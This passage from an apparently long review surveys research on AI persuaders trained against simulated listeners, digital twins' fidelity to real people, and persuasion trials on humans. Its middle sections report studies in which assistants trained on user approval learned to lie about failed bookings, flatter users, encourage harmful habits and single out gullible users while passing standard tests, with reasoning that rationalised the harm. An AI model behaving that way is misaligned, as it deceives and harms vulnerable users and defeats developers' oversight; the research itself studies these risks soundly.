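ToMAP adds two modules that predict the target's thoughts. One prompts the persuader to list three likely objections to its claim. The other is a small classifier that estimates from the conversation how strongly the target agrees with each objection. The persuader receives these predictions when it writes its next argument.

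To calculate the reward, the researchers ask the target how much it agrees with the claim *Q* and with its opposite ¬*Q*, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They combine the answers *s* into one score between 0 and 1:

$$S=0.5+\frac{s(Q)-s(\neg Q)}{8}.$$

When an argument increases the target's agreement, the reward is the increase divided by the remaining distance to full agreement. Moving the target from 0.25 to 0.50 gives a reward of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, and moving it from 0.75 to 0.875 gives 0.125/0.25 = 0.50. The persuader loses reward if agreement falls. This part of the reward does not depend on whether the claim is true. Other parts regulate format and repetition.

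Han and colleagues tested the persuaders on three target models and three sets of topics. A persuader built on the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model shifted agreement by an average of 11.8 percentage points before training, 14.6 after training without the modules and 17.5 after training with them. GPT-4o, a much larger model, averaged 12.5. Against the target used in training, the predictions did not help an untrained persuader, which scored 8.4 without them and 8.2 with them, but a trained one scored 14.5 without them and 19.2 with them. ToMAP is a partial exception to the rule that rehearsal ends with training, because its modules continue to model the listener during each conversation.

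The persuaders also learned what works on a particular target. Without the modules, training made the Qwen persuader worse at persuading Phi-4, a model it had not practised on. On one set of topics, its average shift fell from 23.2 to 16.8. ToMAP scored about the same against Phi-4 as the untrained persuader. A second persuader, based on Llama 3.2, improved against all three targets.

All of ToMAP's targets were language models, which may be easier to persuade than people. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged how far the target had come to agree. Their judgements matched the target's own answers 78% of the time, which suggests that the answers usually fit what the target wrote. The experts did not report whether the arguments had persuaded the experts themselves.

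### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested what an assistant learns when it is trained to get the user's approval, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Companies find this kind of feedback attractive because users click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for free, whereas annotators have to be paid.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In most conversations, a copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual good and bad examples rather than pairs. They repeated the process with the updated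 assistant until the ratings stopped rising.

They built four environments, with conversations of one or two turns:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to indulge a harmful habit and gave high ratings to encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage gambling, drug use, theft and violence. When a simulated pharmacist thought of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, it called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.
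- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did so had a good experience and tended to rate the assistant more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
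- In political conversations, the assistant learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the cause was not specific to Llama.

In these first runs, every user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users give such feedback. The assistant received notes about each user, like those from a chatbot's memory feature. The notes described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. Treating the two groups differently earned more reward because no single approach would please both.

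The assistant could identify gullible users without being told who they were. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than when it was told who was gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Removing sensitive traits from a user's profile may therefore offer little protection if other details correlate with them. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the assistant had to work out the difference as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with others.

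### Why the usual safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. In the therapy conversations, this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed such hints. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining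 borderline cases.

The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users had been vulnerable, their scores did not differ at all, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Detecting it would take an audit designed to find rare targeting. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

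Reading the assistant's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. The researchers asked the therapy assistant to write out its reasoning before replying, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die if he took methamphetamine. The assistant still recommended the drug in all but one of the responses the researchers saw, and in one case it reasoned that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do.

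The assistant had not written out its reasoning during training, so rewarding its replies was enough to distort the reasoning too. As evidence, the researchers give selected examples, which they obtained by repeatedly pressing the assistant for its motives. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's output.

### Whether the simulated feedback was realistic

Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools do not fail every time and that people who take up a harmful habit do not reliably become happier with their chatbot. They reply that they wanted to show that bad behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The 2% result also means that the problem can arise even when most users give sensible feedback. They argue that at least a minority of real users would reward bad behaviour, since people like validation, rate replies before the consequences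 arrive and cannot see everything an assistant does. Repeating the training with real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers also cite a study with human annotators in which training taught models to mislead the people who rated them.

This reply answers the objection that most people would not reward harmful advice, but it is less convincing about the minority who might. The simulated vulnerable users were designed to reward harmful advice, and in the main experiment the notes identified them. Real vulnerable people may rate replies rarely or inconsistently, and their profiles may contain weaker clues. The experiment does not show how much of this noise would stop the assistant from learning to target them.

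### When the assistant cannot tell users apart

Zhang and colleagues examined what happens when the assistant cannot see what each user wants. The simulated users sought emotional support, and the assistant's reward was the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the assistants on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

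The assistant became more likely to side with all authors, not just a particular group. Before training, it told about 34% of authors at fault that they were not in the wrong. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised this share by three to four points. The assistant still distinguished between the two groups of authors as well as before, but it had lowered its standard for siding with either. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect against this. Among authors at fault, the share rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they made no request.

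When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the assistant did learn to target particular users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with at least 96% of the users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with users who had other goals. Hiding information about users may therefore prevent targeting, but the harm then spreads to people who never wanted validation.

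*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes a similar effect to human feedback. If the people who compare replies tend to prefer agreement, training can amplify that preference. The paper proposes a change to the training objective that would keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the mix of simulated users was the main cause of the increase in flattery. By default, 24.6% of the simulated users in the published training system they used are validation-seekers, which was enough to produce the increase. When they trained their main model without any validation-seekers, its level of flattery did not change. A developer could therefore make an assistant more flattering just by using the default mix. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the increase. Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly available models that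 other developers had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than their original versions to side with writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty, although differences in training data and methods could also have contributed.

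## How well simulated respondents and digital twins match real people

The training experiments produced better assistants when the simulated user typed like a real one. But a simulator can type like a person without reproducing that person's opinions or choices. Researchers have checked opinions and choices mostly with surveys and psychology experiments, where a simulated person's answer is easy to compare with the real person's.

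How closely simulated people must match real ones depends on the use. A company that pre-tests an advertisement needs group fidelity, which means that its simulated audience reacts, on average, as the real audience would. No simulated customer has to match a particular real one. An assistant that rehearses on a digital twin also needs individual fidelity, because a twin is only worth building if it predicts how its person differs from other people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can have group fidelity without individual fidelity. If someone randomly shuffles the answers of 1,000 twins among them, the average and the spread stay the same, but the answers no longer predict what each twin's person would say.

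Most studies have compared simulated answers with real ones only at the group level. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. Of these, 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked how the answers were distributed, and six compared predictions with each person's own answers to several questions.

### Simulated groups

Interest in simulated survey respondents grew after Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short demographic descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and reported that its answers reproduced the distribution of opinion in different demographic groups. They called these respondents "silicon samples".

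Later studies found that simulated answers vary too little from person to person and that the relationships between answers often differ from those in human data. The order and labels of the options can also affect the answers. *Synthetic Personalities* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of 5,760 responses and chose an option labelled B over one labelled C 74% of the time.

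More information about the respondents helps with some of this. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. They built personas from people's background and their answers before 2023, then predicted their later answers. They measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions, where 0 means identical. With GPT 5.4, the distance was 0.530 with no information about the respondents, 0.375 with 34 background facts about each, and 0.306 with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers added. The share of individual answers predicted exactly rose much less, from 47.8% to 53.1%.

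Jia and colleagues also clustered the real respondents by their answers, did the same with the simulated ones, and compared the clusters. For most versions, agreement was at about chance level. The best scored 0.133, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a company that used simulated customers to discover its market segments would probably find the wrong ones, even if the overall percentages looked right.

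*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on groups. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games and took part in five published experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then answers as each person.

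When the model had only demographic facts, the spread of its answers was 70% of the human spread. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.57 in the simulation and 0.26 in reality, so simulated conservatives and liberals held the expected views far more consistently than real ones do. Adding the interviews and surveys raised the spread to 87% and lowered the correlation to 0.38. Across eight such distortions, the extra information removed about half of the typical gap between simulation and reality.

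Simulated people overreact to differences between versions, which is the most serious distortion for pre-testing. In the five experiments, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large with demographic facts alone and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys. The simulations ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes, although five is a small number. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic simulation produced a significant effect and the simulation based on surveys alone produced one in the opposite direction. A company comparing two headlines could likewise see a clear winner when real readers have no preference.

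Averages can be wrong too, even when the simulation has a lot of data about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 outcomes. The researchers calculated that a survey of ten people would have about as much error. If the error is the same for every version of a message, it cancels out when the versions are compared, but it would still distort a company's estimate of how many people will subscribe.

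### Measuring a twin against the person's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice. Someone who somewhat agrees with a statement today may strongly agree in two weeks, and no twin could predict both answers from the same information. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the twin}}{\text{test-retest consistency of the person}}.$$

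A value of 100% means that the twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans to build and test digital twins. Participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering over 500 questions in four rounds, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The researchers built the twins from these answers but held back the answers to 16 classic experiments on human judgement and to questions about whether participants would buy each of 40 products. They asked the held-back questions again in the last round to measure how consistently people answered.

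A yes-or-no prediction scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. On a numerical scale, the score was 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The twins averaged 71.72%, and the people's own repeated answers averaged 81.72%. Dividing the first by the second gives 87.76%, but Toubia and colleagues report 87.67%.

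The twins' normalised accuracy of nearly nine tenths overstates how well they match a person, because random guessing scored 59.17%, a normalised accuracy of 72%. The twins covered only 56% of the distance from random guessing to perfect self-consistency.

High normalised accuracy does not require any information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues re-ran the evaluation with a simple rule that predicts each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers. The rule reached a normalised accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for the digital twins. It also beat simulated respondents in three other datasets, including the election survey data from *Out of One, Many*. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because it uses real people's answers to the same question, which are not available for a message that no one has seen yet.

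The interview-based twins did better by this standard. The table shows the share of answers each method got exactly right on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The right-hand column divides each figure by the participants' own consistency.

| Method | Exactly right | Divided by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |
| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
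| Twin with interview only | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |

The original headline figure, repeated in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, was 85%, but the raw figures are more informative. Compared with always guessing the most common answer, demographic facts raised accuracy by about one percentage point, while the interview and surveys together raised it by 13.5, so these twins did reflect something about the individuals they simulated. The interview-only twins still got 67.1% of answers right when a random 80% of the transcript was removed.

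Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions, but participants covered so much in two hours that some of the answers came up anyway. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and provide a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

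The interviews did not help to predict what people do with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one in which a player divides money with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. This failure is important for rehearsal because objectives such as donations and purchases are also decisions about money. A twin that correctly predicts what someone says about generosity may still be wrong about how much they give.

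### High accuracy with little individuality

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from privacy and politics to luxury goods, with 1,784 of the people surveyed for Twin-2K-500. They registered the 164 outcomes in advance and had GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answer the same questions. Besides accuracy, they measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

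| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts was not statistically significant. The full record raised the correlation, but only to about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues liken to the correlation between height and intelligence. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

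Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often give similar answers. Suppose everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A twin that always answers 5 is never more than one point off, so its accuracy is at least 0.83, even though its answers don't distinguish one person from another.

Adding data about each person can also help twins rank people correctly without making their answers more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3, which is one point off for each person. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but puts the two in the right order. This can be enough for a company that wants to contact its most receptive customers first, but not for predicting whether a particular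 customer will say yes.

Correlations can also mislead if researchers calculate them across questions instead of across people. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy traffic jams. A model that predicts this pattern for everyone will produce a high correlation for each person, even without any information about that person. According to Peng and colleagues, this is why an earlier version of the interview study reported much higher correlations than theirs.

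The language model only partly explains the weak result. Peng and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical model on the same personal records and on other participants' real answers to each new question. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins are therefore useful when nobody has answered a question yet. But 500 answers about personality, thinking and preferences may not contain much information about how someone will respond to something new.

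### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from their people:

- Insufficient individuation means that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping is relying too much on demographic facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin with the full record differed by an average of 0.132 from a twin with only demographic facts, and by 0.252 from the real person.
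- Representation bias means that twins match some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- Ideological bias is a consistent lean in the answers. The twins were more trusting of other people than their originals were, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.
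- Hyper-rationality means knowing too much and reasoning too well. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to pick the choices that a skilled reasoner would make.

The measure of stereotyping somewhat overstates the problem because part of the gap between a twin and a person comes from the person's own inconsistency. Twins that run on the same language model do not have that source of disagreement.

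Hyper-rationality is the hardest distortion to remove. Toubia and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary number sways people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins.

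In Park and colleagues' study, which used a newer model, several of the other distortions shrank. Twins built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation more often (75%) than with their own person (61%). Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with their person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). The gap in accuracy between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency, and the twins showed almost no liberal or conservative lean. Hyper-rationality in the economic games did not decrease.

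An assistant that rehearses on hyper-rational twins may overestimate how much a user already knows and how well the user will follow a careful explanation. It could also miss tactics, such as defaults and anchors, that work because people are not perfectly rational. Twins did reproduce some famous effects of this kind, but Peng and colleagues found that they strongly preferred the default option in a classic experiment and not in a new one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. Tests that rely on textbook experiments can therefore make twins look more human than they are. Trials with real listeners are still needed to establish whether twins change their minds when people do.

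### Why more personal data may not help

Ahn and colleagues explain the weak results by splitting each answer into parts. Write $z_{pi}$ for person *p*'s answer to question *i*:

$$z_{pi}=\mu_i+\pi_p+\gamma_{pi}+\varepsilon_{pi}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average answer to the question, $\pi_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, $\gamma_{pi}$ is the person's lasting response to this particular question, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose people rate jazz at 50 out of 100 on average, and Maya rates it at 80. If she generally rates things 5 points above average, and her ratings of jazz would average 75 if she were asked many times, then her 80 is made up of 50 for the average, 5 for her general tendency, 20 for her liking for jazz and 5 for noise.

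Because participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation around the average answers was noise (38.8%), people's general tendencies (6.4%) and their lasting responses to particular questions (54.8%). The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of that part, so most of what the twins missed was predictable in principle.

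This is bad news for rehearsal on a named person, because an assistant compares replies. If *A* and *B* are two replies and *z* is the user's reaction to each, the predictable difference is

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\gamma_{pA}-\gamma_{pB}).$$

The general tendency $\pi_p$ cancels out, so the fact that a user likes everything a little more than other people do is no reason to prefer one reply over the other. The first bracket is the same for every user, so a simulation of an average user can estimate it. A twin can improve on that simulation only by estimating the second bracket, which contains the part that the twins in this study mostly failed to recover. Ahn and colleagues studied survey answers, so the proportions could differ for reactions to an assistant's messages.

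In the data from the 19 studies, the researchers measured how much of the variation around the average answers the predictions explained. The share was 0.10% with no information about the person, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. More data about a person helped, but over 95% of the variation remained unexplained. The 4.44% reflects real knowledge of individuals, since it fell to 0.036% or less when the researchers matched people with predictions made for someone else. Changing the prompt or using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on 4.44%.

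Training the model further on human answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the part of the variation it recovered from question-specific responses fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points, so the added variety did not match how the real people differed from one another. Further training worked better in the interview study, where it raised an openly available model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but that model had trained on other participants' answers to the same survey questions.

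Wang and colleagues tested whether researchers could survey fewer people and let digital twins fill in for the rest without losing precision. In 12 reconstructed studies from Twin-2K-500, the twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying who differed from the average, and using them often did not reliably reduce the number of participants needed. The researchers then tried a study of how Americans think the other party sees them, where a person's own party should strongly predict their answers. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some results but still did not reliably reduce the number of participants needed.

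### Results that favour richer descriptions

*Synthetic Personalities* found much larger gains from personal data than the 19 studies did. The study built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, using up to 728 answers per person, and tested them on 183 other questions. With one model, the average correlation rose from 0.27 with demographic facts to 0.50 with all the data. It rose to 0.59, three times the figure from the 19 studies, when the model could reason before answering. Personal data improved accuracy by as much as 10.8 percentage points over the same model with no information about the person, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 studies. The twins did distinguish between people, since predicting the average for everyone cannot raise the correlation.

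The choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast. The German survey asks about work, income, housing, family and migration, and the researchers randomly assigned each question to the twin's data or to the test. When a test question asked about someone's home, the twin's data therefore often included answers to other questions about that home. The 19 studies asked people to react to new situations. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The question-specific responses that the twins recovered made up 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 others. Ahn and colleagues could not determine whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

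In the German study, twins given people's actual answers were more accurate than twins given a written summary, in every comparison that used all the data. For example, one participant answered that getting annoyed when others take her attention away "does not apply at all" to her, the lowest of six options. Her summary described her only as not reacting annoyed, which lost the strength of her answer. Choosing the most informative questions worked no better than choosing the same number at random.

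Surveys also leave out how people behave in a conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that developers have worked on the simulator and neglected the description of the user it receives. Their descriptions separate what the user wants from how the user behaves, such as how they word requests and respond to mistakes. A simulator uses the description to act out the original conversation again, a language model compares the two versions, and its comments guide a revision of the description. On a scale from 1 to 10, the fidelity of the simulated conversations rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one revision and to 6.10 after ten.

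The researchers then trained a small model to write such descriptions in one step. On 700 conversations from seven datasets, its descriptions led to more faithful simulations than those by GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model. This is good evidence that a poor description can limit a simulator, but weaker evidence about how well simulators predict new conversations. In the main test, the description came from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce, and was revised using comments that compared the simulation with that conversation. A language model also gave the scores, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's preferences. Mehri and colleagues report that their descriptions also improved simulations of tasks they had not been based on, which is closer to what an assistant needs when it rehearses a new reply.

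An assistant with a long record of one user's conversations may have better data for simulating that user than a survey would provide. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers were by far the best predictor of their question-specific responses, and a user's past reactions to similar replies might likewise help predict their reaction to a new one. The advantage would shrink when the assistant tried something the user had never seen.

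### Sounding like a person

A simulation can also seem convincing to people who know the original. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game, a version of the Turing test for a specific person. An interrogator chats by text with two hidden players, the target and an impersonator, and then has to say which is the target. Both players know how the target talks or have data about it. For up to ten minutes they discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so the interrogator cannot just ask about a shared memory.

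Ten groups of three people first played the game without a machine. They relied on writing style, signs of personality and facts about the target's life. The researchers used these clues to design a digital twin of one of the paper's authors. The twin looks up relevant passages in ten years of the author's messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues then served as interrogators.

In 20 rounds, the system played against the real author, and interrogators correctly chose the author in 13. In another ten rounds, the system played against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the system in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance (*p* = 0.26 and 0.34). The 95% intervals are wide, at about 43% to 82% for the author's success rate and about 40% to 89% for the system's success rate against friends. Interrogators may have been unable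 to tell the system from the author, or they may have been right four times out of five. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small to detect anything but large effects, and they present the game itself as their main contribution. Both results are for one person, who has an unusually large archive.

Even a much larger study of this kind would not show that the system can predict what the author thinks. A player can win by copying the author's jokes, spelling and punctuation while inventing the opinions. Writing too formally could make a twin lose even if it predicted every opinion. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related test, the Individual Turing Test, in which further training on a person's messages captured everyday style better, while looking up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. The simulations also fooled strangers far more easily than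 acquaintances. A developer who finds a few simulated replies lifelike is judging them as a stranger would, and has learned little about whether the real user would react the same way.

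## Trials of persuasion on real people

A crude simulation of a listener could still help a persuader if it leads to better messages. Testing this requires an experiment in which some people talk to a persuader that has a model of its listener, others talk to the same persuader without one, and researchers measure how far each group's opinions move. Comparing simulated survey answers with real ones cannot show whether the simulation helps.

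### Personal data, training and a choice of replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 language models argued with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. Their final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

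Personal data made the persuader only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations, the persuader received the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. In others, the researchers used these and nine more facts, such as age, ideology and party, to train the persuader or to choose its replies. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

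The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. The first taught openly available Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It added 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The second is close to rehearsal. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuader generated 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. The reward model estimates the total in the general formula directly, without generating the listener's possible reactions. Choosing replies this way made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which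 made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 points in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

Predicting the listener's reaction made a persuader stronger, but knowing who the listener was added little. The researchers gave the reward model the listener's personal details in a random half of conversations, and the benefit of this also stayed below 1 point.

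Much of the persuaders' success came from the amount of information they gave. Telling them to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably also selecting for something else.

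Its objective did not reward accuracy, and it also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. However, telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a side effect of including more information rather than the reason people changed their minds.

### An earlier result in favour of personal data

Earlier studies suggested that personal data would help more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to the reader's psychological profile. Across four studies totaling 1,788 people, these messages were more influential than generic ones.

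In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned 900 Americans to short text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

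Participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about them than when it was a person without such data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without personal data, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Personal data did not make human opponents more persuasive.

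The 81.2% figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of adding personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. The original article reported this difference as significant (*p* = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (*p* = 0.07). The study therefore does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although many later papers cite it as evidence that it did.

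The corrected result may not conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues'. Each GPT-4 condition had only 150 debates, and the interval is wide enough to include both a small and a large benefit.

If the benefit was larger in the debates, the format could explain it. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the debates with personal data and those without, and they suspect that the data affected which issues GPT-4 raised. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders had room to raise more points, and listeners could mention their own concerns. Participants in the debates were also defending a side they had been assigned, which may have been easier to give up than an opinion of their own.

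### Persuading without working out what the listener thinks

Demographic facts are a poor guide to what someone thinks about a particular choice. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports three experiments with a game that requires much more specific knowledge. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each with known effects on three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI.

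The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if the persuader reveals the right two, but will prefer a different one if the persuader reveals all four. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, but in the other the persuader has to ask.

Three experiments compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first, the target was a program that answered questions honestly and always chose the best proposal given the information it had. In the second, people played the target with assigned values, and in the third, people followed their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

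| Target | What the target knows and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

A persuader who revealed facts at random would convince the program at most about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover what the program knew and valued. Human persuaders asked the program more questions than o3 did (6.1 versus 4.7 per game) and revealed fewer facts (2.5 versus 5.3).

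With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, though its lead was significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. When this information was hidden and the target's values were assigned, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and won 51% of games. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have convinced the program in only 2% of games.

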